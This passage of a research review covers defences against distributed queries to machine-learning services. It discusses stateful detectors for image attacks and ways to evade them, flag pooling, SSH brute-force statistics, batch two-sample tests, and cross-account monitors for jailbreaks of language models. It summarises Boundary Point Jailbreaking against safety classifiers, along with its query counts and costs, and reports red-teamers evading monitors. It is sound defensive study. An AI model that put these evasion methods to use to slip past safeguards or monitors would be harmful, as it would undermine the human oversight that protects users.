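Blacklight's false positive rate is this high mainly because it was 13% in one test on handwritten digits. The success rates with OARS are lower than the "almost 100%" reported earlier because they are averages over all six attacks, whose individual rates against Blacklight ranged from 2% to 100%.

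The new detector also caught 97% of the queries from four different attacks running at once when the attacks had the same target image, and 94% when they had different ones, with false positive rates of 0.06% and 0.07% respectively. This matters for split attacks because an attacker with many accounts could run several searches in parallel.

Its main weakness is that it can't detect an attack until a cluster forms. Two attacks using OARS succeeded on 18% and 20% of CIFAR-10 images because they sometimes needed fewer than ten queries. Li, Zhang and colleagues estimate that an attacker who sends 20 queries a day to avoid detection would need 333 days for an average attack of 6,721 queries, but two days for DPAttack.

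The tests also didn't include an adaptive attack designed to disguise the clusters. OARS and the random alterations that the researchers tried were both designed to defeat pairwise comparisons. The neural network had also been trained on recordings of all six types of attack, so the results provide little evidence of how well it would detect unfamiliar ones.

### Looking at how queries change

Park and colleagues look at the steps between successive queries instead of the queries themselves. Their detector, GWAD, uses the angles between these steps, whose cosine is often close to −1/2 for HopSkipJump, as described earlier. For NES, it is close to −0.71, because NES queries each noise pattern u in a pair, x + u and x − u. The step within a pair is −2u, the step to the next pair is u + v, where v is the next pattern, and the cosine between them is

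−2‖u‖² / (2‖u‖ × √2‖u‖) = −1/√2 ≈ −0.71.

GWAD collects the last 256 cosines in a histogram and uses a small neural network to classify whether the histogram comes from an attack. Park and colleagues trained the network on six attacks against a CIFAR-10 classifier. GWAD detected over 99% of the queries from those attacks on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It also detected all of the queries from two attacks absent from its training data, so it does not seem to depend entirely on having seen an attack before.

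Its false positive rate depends heavily on the traffic. It was 0% for shuffled CIFAR-10 images and for street scenes filmed from a car, 0.03% for ImageNet, and 1.29% for aerial infrared pictures. For consecutive film frames of people's heads, it rose to 17.99%, lower than Blacklight's 25.47% and PIHA's 26.19%.

Spreading queries further apart does little against GWAD, because the angles between random steps don't depend on how long the steps are. The four attacks that Park and colleagues combined with OARS succeeded 0% to 5% of the time against GWAD, compared with 75% to 98% against Blacklight.

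Mixing in harmless queries works much better. With 1.5 harmless queries for each attack query, GWAD still detected everything, but with two, detection dropped to about 80%, and with ten, it fell to almost zero. Park and colleagues treat this as a deliberate tactic that requires the attacker to send more queries. On a shared service, however, other users already send harmless queries. If attack queries make up 1% of the traffic, about 99 harmless ones separate each from the next. Monitoring each account separately would avoid this problem, but GWAD needs 258 queries to fill its histogram, and an attacker with many accounts can send far fewer than that from each.

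GWAD therefore needs another method to pick out the related queries first. Park and colleagues added a filter that reduces each image to an outline and passes on only images that resemble one of the last 100 queries. With this filter, detection recovered to over 99%, even with ten harmless queries for every attack query. On a busy service, the filter would need to compare each image with far more past queries, because if one query in 10,000 belonged to the attack, the last 100 would almost never include another attack query. The filter also reintroduces the image comparison that OARS was designed to defeat, and the OARS results above are for GWAD without the filter.

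### Looking at the classifier's scores

Harmless near-copies, such as video frames, remain a problem for most of these detectors. In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) use the classifier's scores to tell near-copies from attacks. The service has these scores even if it returns only labels. In an attack, each query depends on earlier answers, so the scores tend to be related over time. Lee and colleagues expect no such relation in the scores of successive images from a security camera.

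The detector works in two phases. The first groups similar queries, much as Blacklight does, but it coarsens pixel values more and rounds some of them up at random. It also picks its segments at random instead of always keeping the top hashes. The randomness makes the threshold harder to work out from the detector's responses. Once a group contains 15 queries, the second phase tracks the score that the classifier gives each image for the class it assigned to the first one. It then uses the Ljung–Box test to check whether scores in the series depend on earlier ones. The detector reports an attack if a series without such dependence would produce a result this extreme less than 2.5% of the time.

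Because the second phase clears the harmless groups, the first phase can group queries that are only loosely alike, which makes evasion harder.

Lee and colleagues mixed the first 50 queries of an attack with 5,000 ordinary images and 2,000 video stills. Across five attacks, the detector found all of the attack queries on CIFAR-10 and nearly all on ImageNet. On average, 0% of the flagged queries on CIFAR-10 and 6% on ImageNet were harmless. Lee and colleagues call this share the "false positive rate", but the term usually means the share of harmless queries that were flagged, which would be far lower. For example, if the detector flagged 50 attack queries and three of the 7,000 harmless ones, the rate would be about 6% by their definition and about 0.04% by the usual one. For Blacklight at its default settings, the rate by their definition was 31% on CIFAR-10 and 42% on ImageNet, mostly because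 of the video stills.

In a separate test, the detector classified whole sequences of 50 queries. It flagged all of the attacks and none of the harmless sequences. Blacklight also flagged all of the attacks, but it flagged at least 96% of the harmless video sequences too.

On average, detection took 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet, so a typical DPAttack run could finish before it was detected on ImageNet. The test also used only the start of each attack. Later, an attack such as HopSkipJump sends long runs of random samples around one point, and their scores may show little relation over time. It is unclear how well the second phase would do if it saw only that later part.

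Lee and colleagues tested OARS against the first phase alone, with two attacks and 20 images from each dataset. Neither attack succeeded within 50,000 queries. But OARS also never succeeded against Blacklight on CIFAR-10 in this test, although Li, Zhang and colleagues had measured success rates of 82% and 98% for the same two attacks on that dataset. The settings differed, and Lee and colleagues' version of OARS may have been weaker. They did not test an attack that tries to hide the pattern in the scores.

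Another way to evade Blacklight is to exploit its fingerprints, which only approximate how similar two images are. Small, scattered changes can give nearly identical images different fingerprints. A Boundary Attack that exploited this evaded Blacklight, and the attacker did not first have to study its rejections at length.

### From images to text

Programmers first used fingerprints made of hashed segments on text, to find plagiarised code and spam. Li and colleagues adapted the method to images and also tried Blacklight on a text classifier to illustrate that it could work beyond images.

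The method suits text in one respect, because a segment's hash does not depend on its position. Suppose a detector hashes every run of five words in a 100-word spam message, which gives 96 segments. If the spammer adds a word at the beginning, all 96 still match. If the spammer changes one word in the middle, 91 still match. But replacing every fifth word with a synonym, twenty in all, could change every segment and leave the sales pitch intact.

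Researchers tested the three later designs only on images, and some would transfer to text better than others. Query Provenance Analysis would need a measure of similarity between texts, which embeddings could provide. GWAD relies on random noise in thousands of pixels, and edits to words may not produce the same angles. The score test needs no change because it uses only the classifier's output.

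In the example with forty accounts, the scores fall steadily from 0.87 to 0.48. A detector that recognised the messages as similar could apply the score test after the fifteenth, when the score was still 0.73 and the spammer needed 24 more messages to get one through. If the forty messages were independent trial queries instead of successive edits, the test might find nothing.

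## When do weak signals from many users add up to a detectable one?

The detectors in the previous section look for queries that resemble one another. A service can also count how many queries the classifier flags across many accounts, which doesn't require comparing them. If an attacker's queries trigger flags slightly more often than other people's, the total rises even when no single account looks unusual. Whether the rise is noticeable depends on how much harmless traffic the total includes.

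### Three hundred accounts

Suppose a classifier flags 1% of harmless queries and 3% of an attacker's. The attacker has 300 accounts and sends 50 queries from each, or 15,000 in all. An attacking account gets 1.5 flags on average, and an honest account with 50 queries gets 0.5.

If the service investigates every account with five or more flags, it catches about five of the attacker's accounts (1.7%). An honest account has a 0.015% chance of reaching five flags, so if the service has 200,000 accounts of this size, it would also investigate about 29 honest ones. Lowering the threshold to three flags catches 57 of the attacker's accounts, along with nearly 2,800 honest ones.

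If the service could count the flags on the attacker's 15,000 queries together, it would find about 450, while the same amount of harmless traffic would produce 150. The standard deviation, which measures how much such a count varies by chance, is √(15,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 12, so the excess of 300 flags is about 25 standard deviations. Chance alone produces an excess of three standard deviations about once in 740 counts and practically never produces one of 25.

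In reality the service doesn't know which queries are the attacker's, so the pool will include harmless ones. If it contains N queries, of which m are the attacker's, and the flag rates are p for harmless queries and q for the attacker's, the excess in standard deviations is

z = m(q − p) / √(N × p(1 − p)).

The numerator grows with the number of attack queries, and the denominator grows with the square root of the total number of queries in the pool.

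| Queries in the pool | Attacker's share | Flags expected without an attack | Standard deviation | Excess of 300 flags, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 100% | 150 | 12 | 24.6 |
| 100,000 | 15% | 1,000 | 31 | 9.5 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.15% | 100,000 | 315 | 0.95 |

The attack can't be distinguished from ordinary variation in a day's traffic of 10 million queries, but it is obvious in a group of 100,000 related queries if the group includes all of the attacker's queries. Grouping the right queries helps because it leaves out harmless traffic that makes the attack harder to detect.

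The number of accounts doesn't appear in the formula. An attacker who sent one query from each of 15,000 accounts would produce the same 450 flags. Sending fewer queries helps the attacker. DPAttack, the image attack that took a median of 39 queries, might trigger about 20 flags if half of its queries landed on the forbidden side of the boundary. That is 0.6 standard deviations in a group of 100,000 queries but about six in a group of 1,000, so detecting short attacks requires much smaller groups.

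An attack becomes easier to detect the longer it continues. An attacker who sent 15,000 queries every day would add 3,000 flags in ten days, ten times the one-day excess, while the standard deviation of the total would only roughly triple. The excess would then reach three standard deviations, even without any grouping.

### Why most alarms are false when attacks are rare

The five-flag limit would lead the service to about 34 accounts, 29 of them honest, although each honest account was very unlikely to reach it. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, analysed this problem for software that searches computer logs for break-ins. The share of alarms that are real follows from Bayes' theorem:

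P(attack | alarm) = P(attack) × P(alarm | attack) / P(alarm).

P(alarm) includes false alarms, which make up most of it when attacks are rare. This is why the spam filter in the first section blocked about 1,000 legitimate messages to catch 10 spam messages.

For computer logs, Axelsson assumed a small site with 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. The table shows the formula's results for a detector that never misses an intrusion.

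| False alarm rate | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 17% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 67% |

If the detector caught only 70% of intrusions, the last figure would fall from 67% to 58%. Missing almost a third of attacks therefore reduces the value of an alarm much less than a tenfold increase in false alarms does. The share of alarms that are false matters even when the daily number looks manageable, because studies of power station and factory operators, cited by Axelsson, suggest that most people lose faith in an alarm by the time half of its warnings are false.

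Pooling reduces the number of decisions. A service that divided its 10 million queries into 100 groups would make 100 decisions a day instead of 200,000. If it investigated any group more than four standard deviations above normal, chance alone would produce only one or two false alarms a year, and the group with the attack would be 9.5 standard deviations above normal.

But that alarm would cover 100,000 queries, 85% of them harmless. Even among the 1,300 flagged queries in the group, 850 would come from honest users. The service would know that something was wrong but not which accounts to close.

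### Password guessing from thousands of machines

Network defenders faced the same problem with SSH, a standard way of logging in to remote computers. Attackers try to guess passwords, so many servers block any address that fails too often. *Low, slow, distributed SSH username brute forcing* (Haugsness, 2008) describes a server that received 216 login attempts in 32 hours from at least 138 addresses, with no more than 20 attempts in any hour. The attempts were clearly coordinated, because together they went through possible usernames in order, starting at "aaa".

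Javed and Paxson (2013), in *Detecting Stealthy, Distributed SSH Brute-Forcing*, looked for such attacks in eight years of records from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. They first removed the machines that a simple per-address limit would catch. Then they counted failed logins across the site in each successive block of 100 attempts. Legitimate users failed about seven times per block.

A fixed limit on this count would miss a small but lasting increase, so Javed and Paxson used a cumulative sum:

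Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + Yₙ − 7 − 5).

Yₙ is the number of failures in block n, 7 is the normal average, and 5 is a margin that pulls the sum S back towards zero when there is no attack. The detector raises an alarm when S exceeds 20. If an attack adds ten failures to every block, Y averages 17 and S rises by an average of 5 per block, so the alarm comes after about five blocks, or 50 guesses. The site had around 500 password logins a day, and an attacker could make about 45 guesses a day on average without detection.

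The method also needs an estimate of how much the count varies without an attack. If every login had the same independent 7% chance of failing, the standard deviation would be about 2.6 failures per block, but it was actually 4.2. Some users fail more often than others, and someone who has forgotten a password will fail several times in a row. Javed and Paxson therefore used a beta-binomial distribution, in which the chance of failure itself varies from block to block.

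With this model they calculated one false alarm per 3,720 blocks. At five blocks a day, that is about one every two years, although the paper gives it as two a year. When they ran the detector on data with the attacks removed, it raised 12 false alarms in eight years, three times as many as the calculated rate implies. Even this model, which allows for more variation, may have allowed for too little.

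The flag counts in the earlier example have the same weakness, because the formula for z assumes that the classifier flags harmless queries at a constant rate. Suppose the rate varies from day to day around 1%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. In a pool of 10 million queries, this variation typically shifts the total by about 10,000 flags, while the attack adds only 300. In the group of 100,000, the excess from the attack falls from 9.5 standard deviations to 2.9. Waiting for more traffic then solves the problem only if the variation averages out over time.

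To work out who was responsible for each alarm, Javed and Paxson removed the machine with the most failed logins and checked whether the alarm remained. In about three-quarters of cases the alarm disappeared, so one machine had caused it. In the other cases, they set aside users who had logged in successfully before and grouped machines that had tried the same servers or usernames. They did much of this grouping by hand.

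The method flagged 99 suspected periods of attack, nine of which were false alarms. The remaining 90 made up 35 campaigns. These involved 9,306 attacking machines, and the method wrongly included 37 harmless ones. Attackers broke in during two of the campaigns, one of which the laboratory had apparently missed. A detector that watched each address across the whole network could have caught many but not all of the campaigns. In one, 1,097 machines together targeted only 22 of the laboratory's computers over several months. Nobody knows how many attacks the method missed, because the laboratory had no complete record of attacks to compare the results with.

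The site was small enough for this to work without grouping the logins first. Few attackers could cause ten extra failures per 100 attempts on a busy online service. In *Fingerprinting Tooling used for SSH Compromisation Attempts*, Ghiëtte, Griffioen and Doerr proposed another basis for grouping. An attacker who uses many machines will probably run the same software on all of them, so signs of that software can link the machines.

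### A few suspicious accounts among many

A site-wide total can miss an attack that is concentrated in a few accounts. Suppose the 300 extra flags come from 60 accounts with a flag rate of 11%, instead of 300 accounts at 3%. The total for 10 million queries still rises by less than one standard deviation. But about 31 accounts have six or more flags, compared with about two expected by chance.

The service has no way of knowing beforehand that six is the right number to look for. A method called higher criticism tries many thresholds and takes the one with the most surprising result. The name comes from the statistician John Tukey, who told students about a young psychologist who ran 250 tests and was pleased that 11 were significant at the 5% level. Chance alone should have produced 12.5. Tukey's remedy was to test the whole collection with

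HC(α) = √n × (fraction significant at level α − α) / √(α(1 − α)),

where n is the number of tests. In the story, α is 0.05 and the result is −0.43, whereas a value of 2 or more would suggest a real effect somewhere. This is the z-score from the pooling example, with significant tests in place of flags.

*Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) extended the idea by taking the largest value of HC across all levels up to some maximum. To apply this to accounts, a service would give each one a p-value, the probability that an honest account would look at least as suspicious. Trying many levels makes high values more common by chance, so a threshold of 2 is too low. In simulations of 125,000 tests with no real effect, a slightly modified version of the statistic exceeded 3.3 in 5% of runs.

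Donoho and Jin (2015), in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, simulated collections of a million scores with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, except that one score in a thousand had an average of 2. Higher criticism clearly separated these collections from ones without the exceptions. The sum of all the scores would be only two standard deviations higher than expected by chance. Counting the scores above 2 works better, because chance produces about 22,750 and the exceptions add about 480, an excess of 3.2 standard deviations. Counting the scores above 4 works better still, because chance produces only about 32 and the exceptions add 23, an excess of 4.0 standard deviations. This matches Donoho and Jin's theory, which predicts that the best threshold for weak signals is about twice the signals' own average, where any score is unlikely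 to land but an ordinary one is much less likely to than a signal.

The theory also gives a limit. Let n be the number of accounts, n^(1−β) the number that belong to the attacker, and μ = √(2r × ln n) the average score of an attacking account. For very large n, detection is possible if

r > β − 1/2, when β is between 1/2 and 3/4, or
r > (1 − √(1 − β))², when β is between 3/4 and 1.

Every method fails below this boundary, while higher criticism succeeds above it without requiring r or β as inputs. With 200,000 accounts, β = 1/2 corresponds to about 450 attacking accounts and β = 3/4 to about 21. Looking for the single most suspicious account works as well as higher criticism when there are fewer than about 21 attacking accounts, but it requires stronger signals when there are more.

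These results assume independent scores and a known distribution for honest users, and a real service has neither. They also don't rescue the original example. With 300 attacking accounts at a flag rate of 3%, every threshold from one flag to six gives an excess of about one standard deviation or less, the same as the total. An attacker who spreads the suspicious queries evenly over enough accounts leaves nothing for higher criticism to find. (A later section covers proofs that some cooperation between accounts is impossible to detect.)

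### Comparing whole batches of traffic

Counting flags discards most of the information the service has about each query. With a flagging threshold of 0.5, scores of 0.49 and 0.01 both count as unflagged, even though a batch full of 0.49s would be very unusual. A two-sample test uses more of this information by checking whether a batch of new queries differs from a batch of normal ones by more than two normal batches usually differ from each other.

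The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this for a single number, such as a classifier's score. It finds the threshold at which the share of scores below it differs most between the batches. If that threshold is 0.2, and 90% of normal queries score below it but only 80% of the new batch do, the gap is 10 percentage points. With a large normal sample, a gap of that size is significant at the 5% level in a batch of about 185 queries. If the attacker's share were half as large, the gap would shrink to 5 points, and the batch would need about 740 queries. Halving the attacker's share quadruples the traffic needed, as in the formula for z.

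Sun and Lampert, in *KS(conf)*, used this test to detect when an image classifier receives inputs unlike those it was built for. A detector that checks one image at a time can catch more unusual images only by raising more false alarms. This test checks images in batches, and a larger batch improves detection at the same false alarm rate. It can also detect a change in the mix of familiar inputs. In their example, a supermarket suddenly sells only its cheaper products, each of which is normal. An attack made up of ordinary-looking queries could change the traffic in the same way.

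An embedding consists of hundreds of numbers, so comparing queries by meaning takes either a way to condense them first, the approach in *Failing Loudly* (2018), or a test that handles many numbers at once. One such test is maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It relies on a similarity function, k, which is close to 1 for two queries with nearly the same embedding and close to 0 for unrelated ones. For a new batch X and a normal batch Y,

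MMD² = (average k within X) + (average k within Y) − 2 × (average k between X and Y).

If both batches come from the same kind of traffic, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. Suppose the average similarity is 0.5 among attack queries, 0.3 among normal ones and 0.2 between the two kinds. A batch of only attack queries then scores 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.4. Mixing in normal queries multiplies this score by the square of the attacker's share of the batch, so it falls to 0.004 at 10% and 0.001 at 5%.

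### How detection falls with dilution

*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) tests MMD on model extraction, the model stealing described earlier. Individual extraction queries are often ordinary questions or sentences from Wikipedia. The detector compares the embeddings of 1,500 incoming queries with 20 batches of past harmless queries and averages the results. It sets its threshold by comparing harmless batches with one another, so it needs no examples of attacks.

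The table gives averages over 14 combinations of attack and normal traffic. It also includes the strongest of the six alternatives, the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far queries lie from the centre of normal traffic, adjusted for that traffic's spread.

| Attacker's share | Attack queries per 1,500 | Batches detected by MMD | Batches detected by Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
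| 100% | 1,500 | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 750 | 100% | 99.0% |
| 25% | 375 | 100% | 91.9% |
| 10% | 150 | 93.7% | 83.2% |
| 5% | 75 | 59.0% | 70.5% |
| None (false positives) | 0 | 0.3% | 14.2% |

The Mahalanobis distance catches more attacks at a 5% share, but it flags one harmless batch in seven. A service with 10 million queries a day would have about 6,700 batches, so even MMD's 0.3% rate would produce about 20 false alarms a day.

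Batch size affects detection as much as the theory suggests. In a test on five of the combinations, increasing the batch size from 100 to 1,500 queries raised the detection rate from 1.2% to 74.4% at a 5% share, and from 4.8% to 93.6% at a 10% share.

Liu and colleagues present the mixed batches as a model of an attacker who spreads queries across accounts, though the experiment had no accounts. In the example with 300 accounts, a random batch from the whole service would contain only two or three attack queries, so few that detection would be unlikely, judging by these results. In the related group of 100,000, each batch would contain about 225, and detection should be above 90% if the attack stood out as clearly as the ones in the experiment. However, a group of related queries differs from general traffic even when everyone in it is honest, so the service would have to compare it with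 past harmless queries on the same subject.

Attackers can choose queries that look more like normal traffic. Liu and colleagues tried two ways of doing this in one of the 14 settings. At a 5% share, detection fell from 84% to 70% with one method and 78% with the other, but it stayed at 100% for shares of 10% or more. The disguise also made the attack less useful, lowering the copied model's accuracy from 76% to 67%. They note that a more determined attacker might do better.

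The collection of past harmless queries is a more serious weakness, because a slow attack can get into it unnoticed. When 1% of the collection came from the attacker, detection of batches with a 5% attack share fell from 59.7% to 31.0%. When 5% of the collection came from the attacker, the detector flagged 62.7% of harmless batches and only 0.3% of those with a 5% attack share, because its baseline for normal traffic now included 5% attack queries. An attacker who did this on purpose would be poisoning the detector before evading it.

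*Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* (2026) applies the same approach to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a language model's safeguards. The test uses the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally while processing a prompt, instead of a separate embedding. It also needs an attack-free reference collection. On a set of jailbreaks for the Llama 3 model, it detected attacks significantly better than standard two-sample tests. The percentages in the table may not apply to jailbreaks, which may stand out from normal traffic more or less than extraction queries do.

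An MMD alarm applies to a whole batch and doesn't identify the queries that triggered it. The jailbreak test also shows which features of the hidden states differ from normal, which could help a service find the prompts responsible. In the experiment, the jailbreaks fell into two nearly unrelated groups, one that made the request directly and one that surrounded it with other text. A detector that looked for a single typical jailbreak pattern could miss one of the groups.

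## Does cross-account monitoring work for language models?

Monitors that look across accounts have caught attacks on language models that monitors of single conversations missed. In one test they also blocked ten times as many harmless requests, and they failed when researchers designed attacks specifically against them. The design with the most evidence groups requests by meaning as they arrive and passes suspicious groups to a second language model. It decides on each request, so it can interrupt an attack before it finishes, unlike the two-sample tests in the previous section, which raise one alarm for a whole batch.

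### Why text is harder than images

Someone who wants a forbidden answer from a chatbot can reword the question completely without changing its meaning, so a detector has to compare meanings, which is harder to do reliably than comparing pixels.

Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* that harmless users of language models often send similar requests, so a group of similar requests is weak evidence of an attack. Image detectors have this difficulty too, but mostly with special kinds of traffic such as video frames.

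Repetition is common in public chat logs. In WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots, *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) found a single prompt template in as many as 81,196 conversations. Much of this repetition comes from software. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) mentions bots that request image descriptions or label data, and whose prompts all begin the same way. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) started with 1,016,665 English conversations from a newer version of WildChat, with exact duplicates already removed. Filtering out frequently repeated prompts removed about three-quarters of these conversations, leaving 247,830.

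Different people also send similar prompts. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found many duplicate or very similar prompts on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare language models, both within a month and from one month to the next. *Towards AI Search Paradigm* (2025) gives the example of two users who ask for the history of Hawaii in slightly different words.

A text version of Blacklight, which rejects any query that closely resembles an earlier one, would block much of this traffic. A detector for language models has to find the group and then judge whether what the group is asking for is harmful.

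### Why the question became pressing

Developers have mostly relied on classifiers that judge one exchange at a time, and some of these have held up well. Human testers spent about 3,700 hours trying to get past Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which screen both users' messages and the models' answers. They found only one universal jailbreak, a piece of text that gets many different forbidden questions past the safeguards.

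*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani et al., February 2026) showed that an automated search could find universal jailbreaks too. The search's only feedback was whether the service blocked each query. The researchers ran it in November 2025 against the classifiers that screen for biological misuse on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. They then put new harmful questions to each model and scored the answers for specific technical details. Without the attack, the average score was 0% on both models.

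| Target | Queries | Cost | Average score after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers | 660,000 | $330 | 25.5% (68% with some extra prompting) |
| GPT-5's input classifier | 800,000 | $210 | 75.6% |

The attack is cheap to run, but *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a UK AI Security Institute post about the same work, reports that it took months to develop. A researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with the institute's help. The institute also notes that the GPT-5 attack ran on accounts that OpenAI had exempted from bans. On ordinary accounts, the repeated flags would probably have led to a ban.

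An attacker could try to avoid bans by splitting the search across accounts, but at this scale that would be expensive. Neither source gives the number of flags. In image attacks, the low end of the range is about half of all queries. If the service flagged half of the 660,000 queries here and closed each account after seven flags, the search would use up about 47,000 accounts. At the average US price given earlier, phone verification for those accounts would cost about $12,000, compared with $330 for the queries.

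An attack that produced 330,000 flags would also be visible in the service's total. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that the successor to Anthropic's system refuses 0.05% of real traffic, which would be 5,000 refusals a day on a service with 10 million daily queries. Even if the attacker spread the attack over a month, it would add 11,000 flags a day and roughly triple the daily total.

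Davies and colleagues conclude that classifiers of single interactions need support from "batch-level monitoring", which looks for patterns across many interactions. Better classifiers may still make the search longer, and both companies have developed countermeasures to this attack. In over 1,700 hours of testing, nobody got the newer Anthropic system to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an undefended model would. But *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the US think tank CNAS, reports that the institute found a universal jailbreak for a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, within six hours in April 2026.

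Some enforcement already in use depends on knowing who sent a request. In its guidance for developers, OpenAI describes a record for each customer organisation and, if the customer supplies identifiers, for each end user. An organisation that repeatedly reaches high risk thresholds gets a warning. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, it loses access to GPT-5. OpenAI tells developers that blocking an individual user works only if they can stop that person from opening another account.

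### How an online monitor groups requests

The monitor that Brown and colleagues built does not depend on the account. They designed it for decomposition attacks by AI agents, in which each account asks for one piece of a larger task. It handles each request in five steps:

1. A language model reads the request, together with the conversation so far, and gives it a suspicion score from 0 to 1. This is the standard monitor, and it can refuse the request outright.
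2. An embedding model computes an embedding of the same text.
3. The monitor compares this embedding with the centre of every existing cluster of requests, whoever sent them. The request joins the nearest cluster and shifts its centre slightly, or starts a new cluster if none is close enough.
4. The cluster stores its suspicious requests in order of their scores, without duplicates.
5. If the evidence is strong enough, a second model reads the new request alongside the most suspicious earlier ones in the cluster, and decides whether to allow it.

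In symbols, let e be the embedding of the new request and c₁ to c_M the centres of the M clusters. The nearest cluster j* is the one with the largest inner product ⟨e, c_j⟩, a measure of similarity. The request joins that cluster if

⟨e, c_j*⟩ ≥ τ,

and otherwise opens a new one. If τ were 0.6, a request with a similarity of 0.72 to one cluster and 0.41 to another would join the first. The monitor merges clusters that keep attracting the same requests.

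The last step runs if the new request's score is high but still too low for an immediate refusal. It also runs if at least k earlier requests reached a minimum score and the cluster's k highest scores add up to more than a set limit, which allows several weak signals to trigger it together.

Suppose k is 5, the limit is 2 and the minimum score is 0.3. (Brown and colleagues tuned the real values on separate data.) Forty accounts each send one piece of a task, and every piece scores 0.45. The standard monitor allows each piece, but once the cluster holds five, their scores add to 2.25 and the second model reads them together. If every piece scored 0.1, like the forty harmless-looking questions in the first section, the five highest scores would add to only 0.5 and the second model would never read them. The second model therefore reads the pieces together only if they look slightly suspicious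 as well as similar.

The second model's input identifies the session each request came from. Its instructions are to treat a pattern that recurs across sessions as much stronger evidence than repetition within one session, and not to refuse a request just because it mentions software vulnerabilities.

Grouping requests as they arrive keeps the cost down. For each request, it is roughly

(standard score) + d × M + M log M + q × C,

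where d is the length of the embedding, M log M covers sorting the clusters by similarity, C is the cost of the second model, and q is 1 if the monitor calls that model and 0 if it doesn't. Comparing the request with all N earlier ones would take d × N steps, and regrouping everything from scratch would take d × N². With embeddings of 1,000 numbers, a million earlier requests and 5,000 clusters, the three methods would take about 5 million, 1 billion and 10¹⁵ steps. The saving depends on there being far fewer clusters than requests.

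Brown and colleagues found that response times for about 99% of requests stayed close to those with the standard monitor alone. The rest are delayed because the second model has to read them.

### What the monitor caught

The test attacks were attempts at hard cybersecurity exercises. A weaker model solved none of the exercises alone, but solved about 37% of them by giving disguised pieces to a stronger model. Brown and colleagues mixed these conversations with harmless ones, mostly from coding agents, at a ratio of 1 to 10 or 1 to 100. The 1 to 100 mix had 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 harmless ones.

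Both monitors used the same language model as a judge. The table compares them at several settings, since either one can catch more attacks by refusing more harmless conversations.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Cross-account | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
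| 100 | Cross-account | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Cross-account | 85.0% | 4.30% |

The cross-account monitor is modestly better than the standard monitor at every setting. It catches about ten percentage points more attacks at a similar false positive rate, or the same share of attacks with half as many false positives. The standard monitor also does much better here than in the separate test that produced the 20% figure in the first section.

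An attack counts as caught once the monitor refuses any one of its requests, so the timing matters too. In the larger mix, Brown and colleagues measured the time to detection as 25.4 harmful steps for the cross-account monitor and 37.2 for the standard one, a reduction of almost a third. Attacks that a monitor missed counted at their full length. In this comparison, the cross-account monitor also caught more attacks, 85.0% against 68.3%, and refused 4.30% of harmless conversations.

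These false positive rates are high for a real service. At 1.47%, the monitor refused about 400 harmless conversations in a mix that contained 272 harmful ones. That rate is about 30 times the 0.05% reported for Anthropic's newer classifiers, although those screen different traffic for different harms. The rates are high partly because Brown and colleagues deliberately used a strict policy, which forbade exercises that many security professionals do for practice.

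Real attacks are also much rarer than one conversation in a hundred. Brown and colleagues report that the cross-account monitor's advantage over the standard monitor narrows as harmless traffic grows very large. They say the cross-account monitor works best if the service can first filter out much of that traffic. The table shows about the same gap at both ratios, so any narrowing presumably appears at other settings or in larger mixes.

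### Two months of red-teaming

Brown and colleagues then had six people attack successive versions of the monitor for two months. These red-teamers could see how the monitor worked, including the suspicion score and cluster of each request, and could open new sessions whenever they liked. They produced more than 100,000 attacks across 2,985 sessions and 1,159 user IDs.

Brown and colleagues found that requests from the same attack could end up in neighbouring clusters, which delayed the review. Ambiguous requests could also stay in a cluster's memory for too long, which led the second model to refuse harmless users. They therefore made the monitor consult a set of related clusters instead of only the nearest one, remove duplicates, and show the second model only the most suspicious evidence.

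The monitor caught all 29 sessions in which red-teamers split a task within one conversation. It also caught 528 of 644 sessions (82%) in which they tried to mislead the second model with false evidence.

More surprisingly, the monitor caught many ordinary jailbreaks, which put the whole harmful request into one conversation. It was not designed for these, but the red-teamers had reused variants of the same jailbreak under different user IDs. The monitor flagged new requests more often as related activity in other sessions increased. By contrast, as a conversation got longer, the flagging rate rose early on and then levelled off.

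Switching accounts clears an attacker's history, but the attacker usually reuses whatever worked on the last one. The exercise may exaggerate this reuse, since six people who average more than 16,000 attacks each are bound to repeat themselves. An attacker who uses a finished jailbreak only once leaves nothing to match across accounts. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that someone who works hard to disguise a task or has a strong jailbreak can still hide evidence and complete part of the task.

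### A test against iterative attacks

Boundary Point Jailbreaking is an iterative attack, meaning that it keeps revising its text in response to the verdicts. In November 2026, Sabolić and colleagues published the first test of cross-account monitoring against attacks of this kind. They assumed that the attacker could use any number of accounts, and gave the defender no account information at all. (The next section covers TwinGate and other work on accounts that a service cannot link.)

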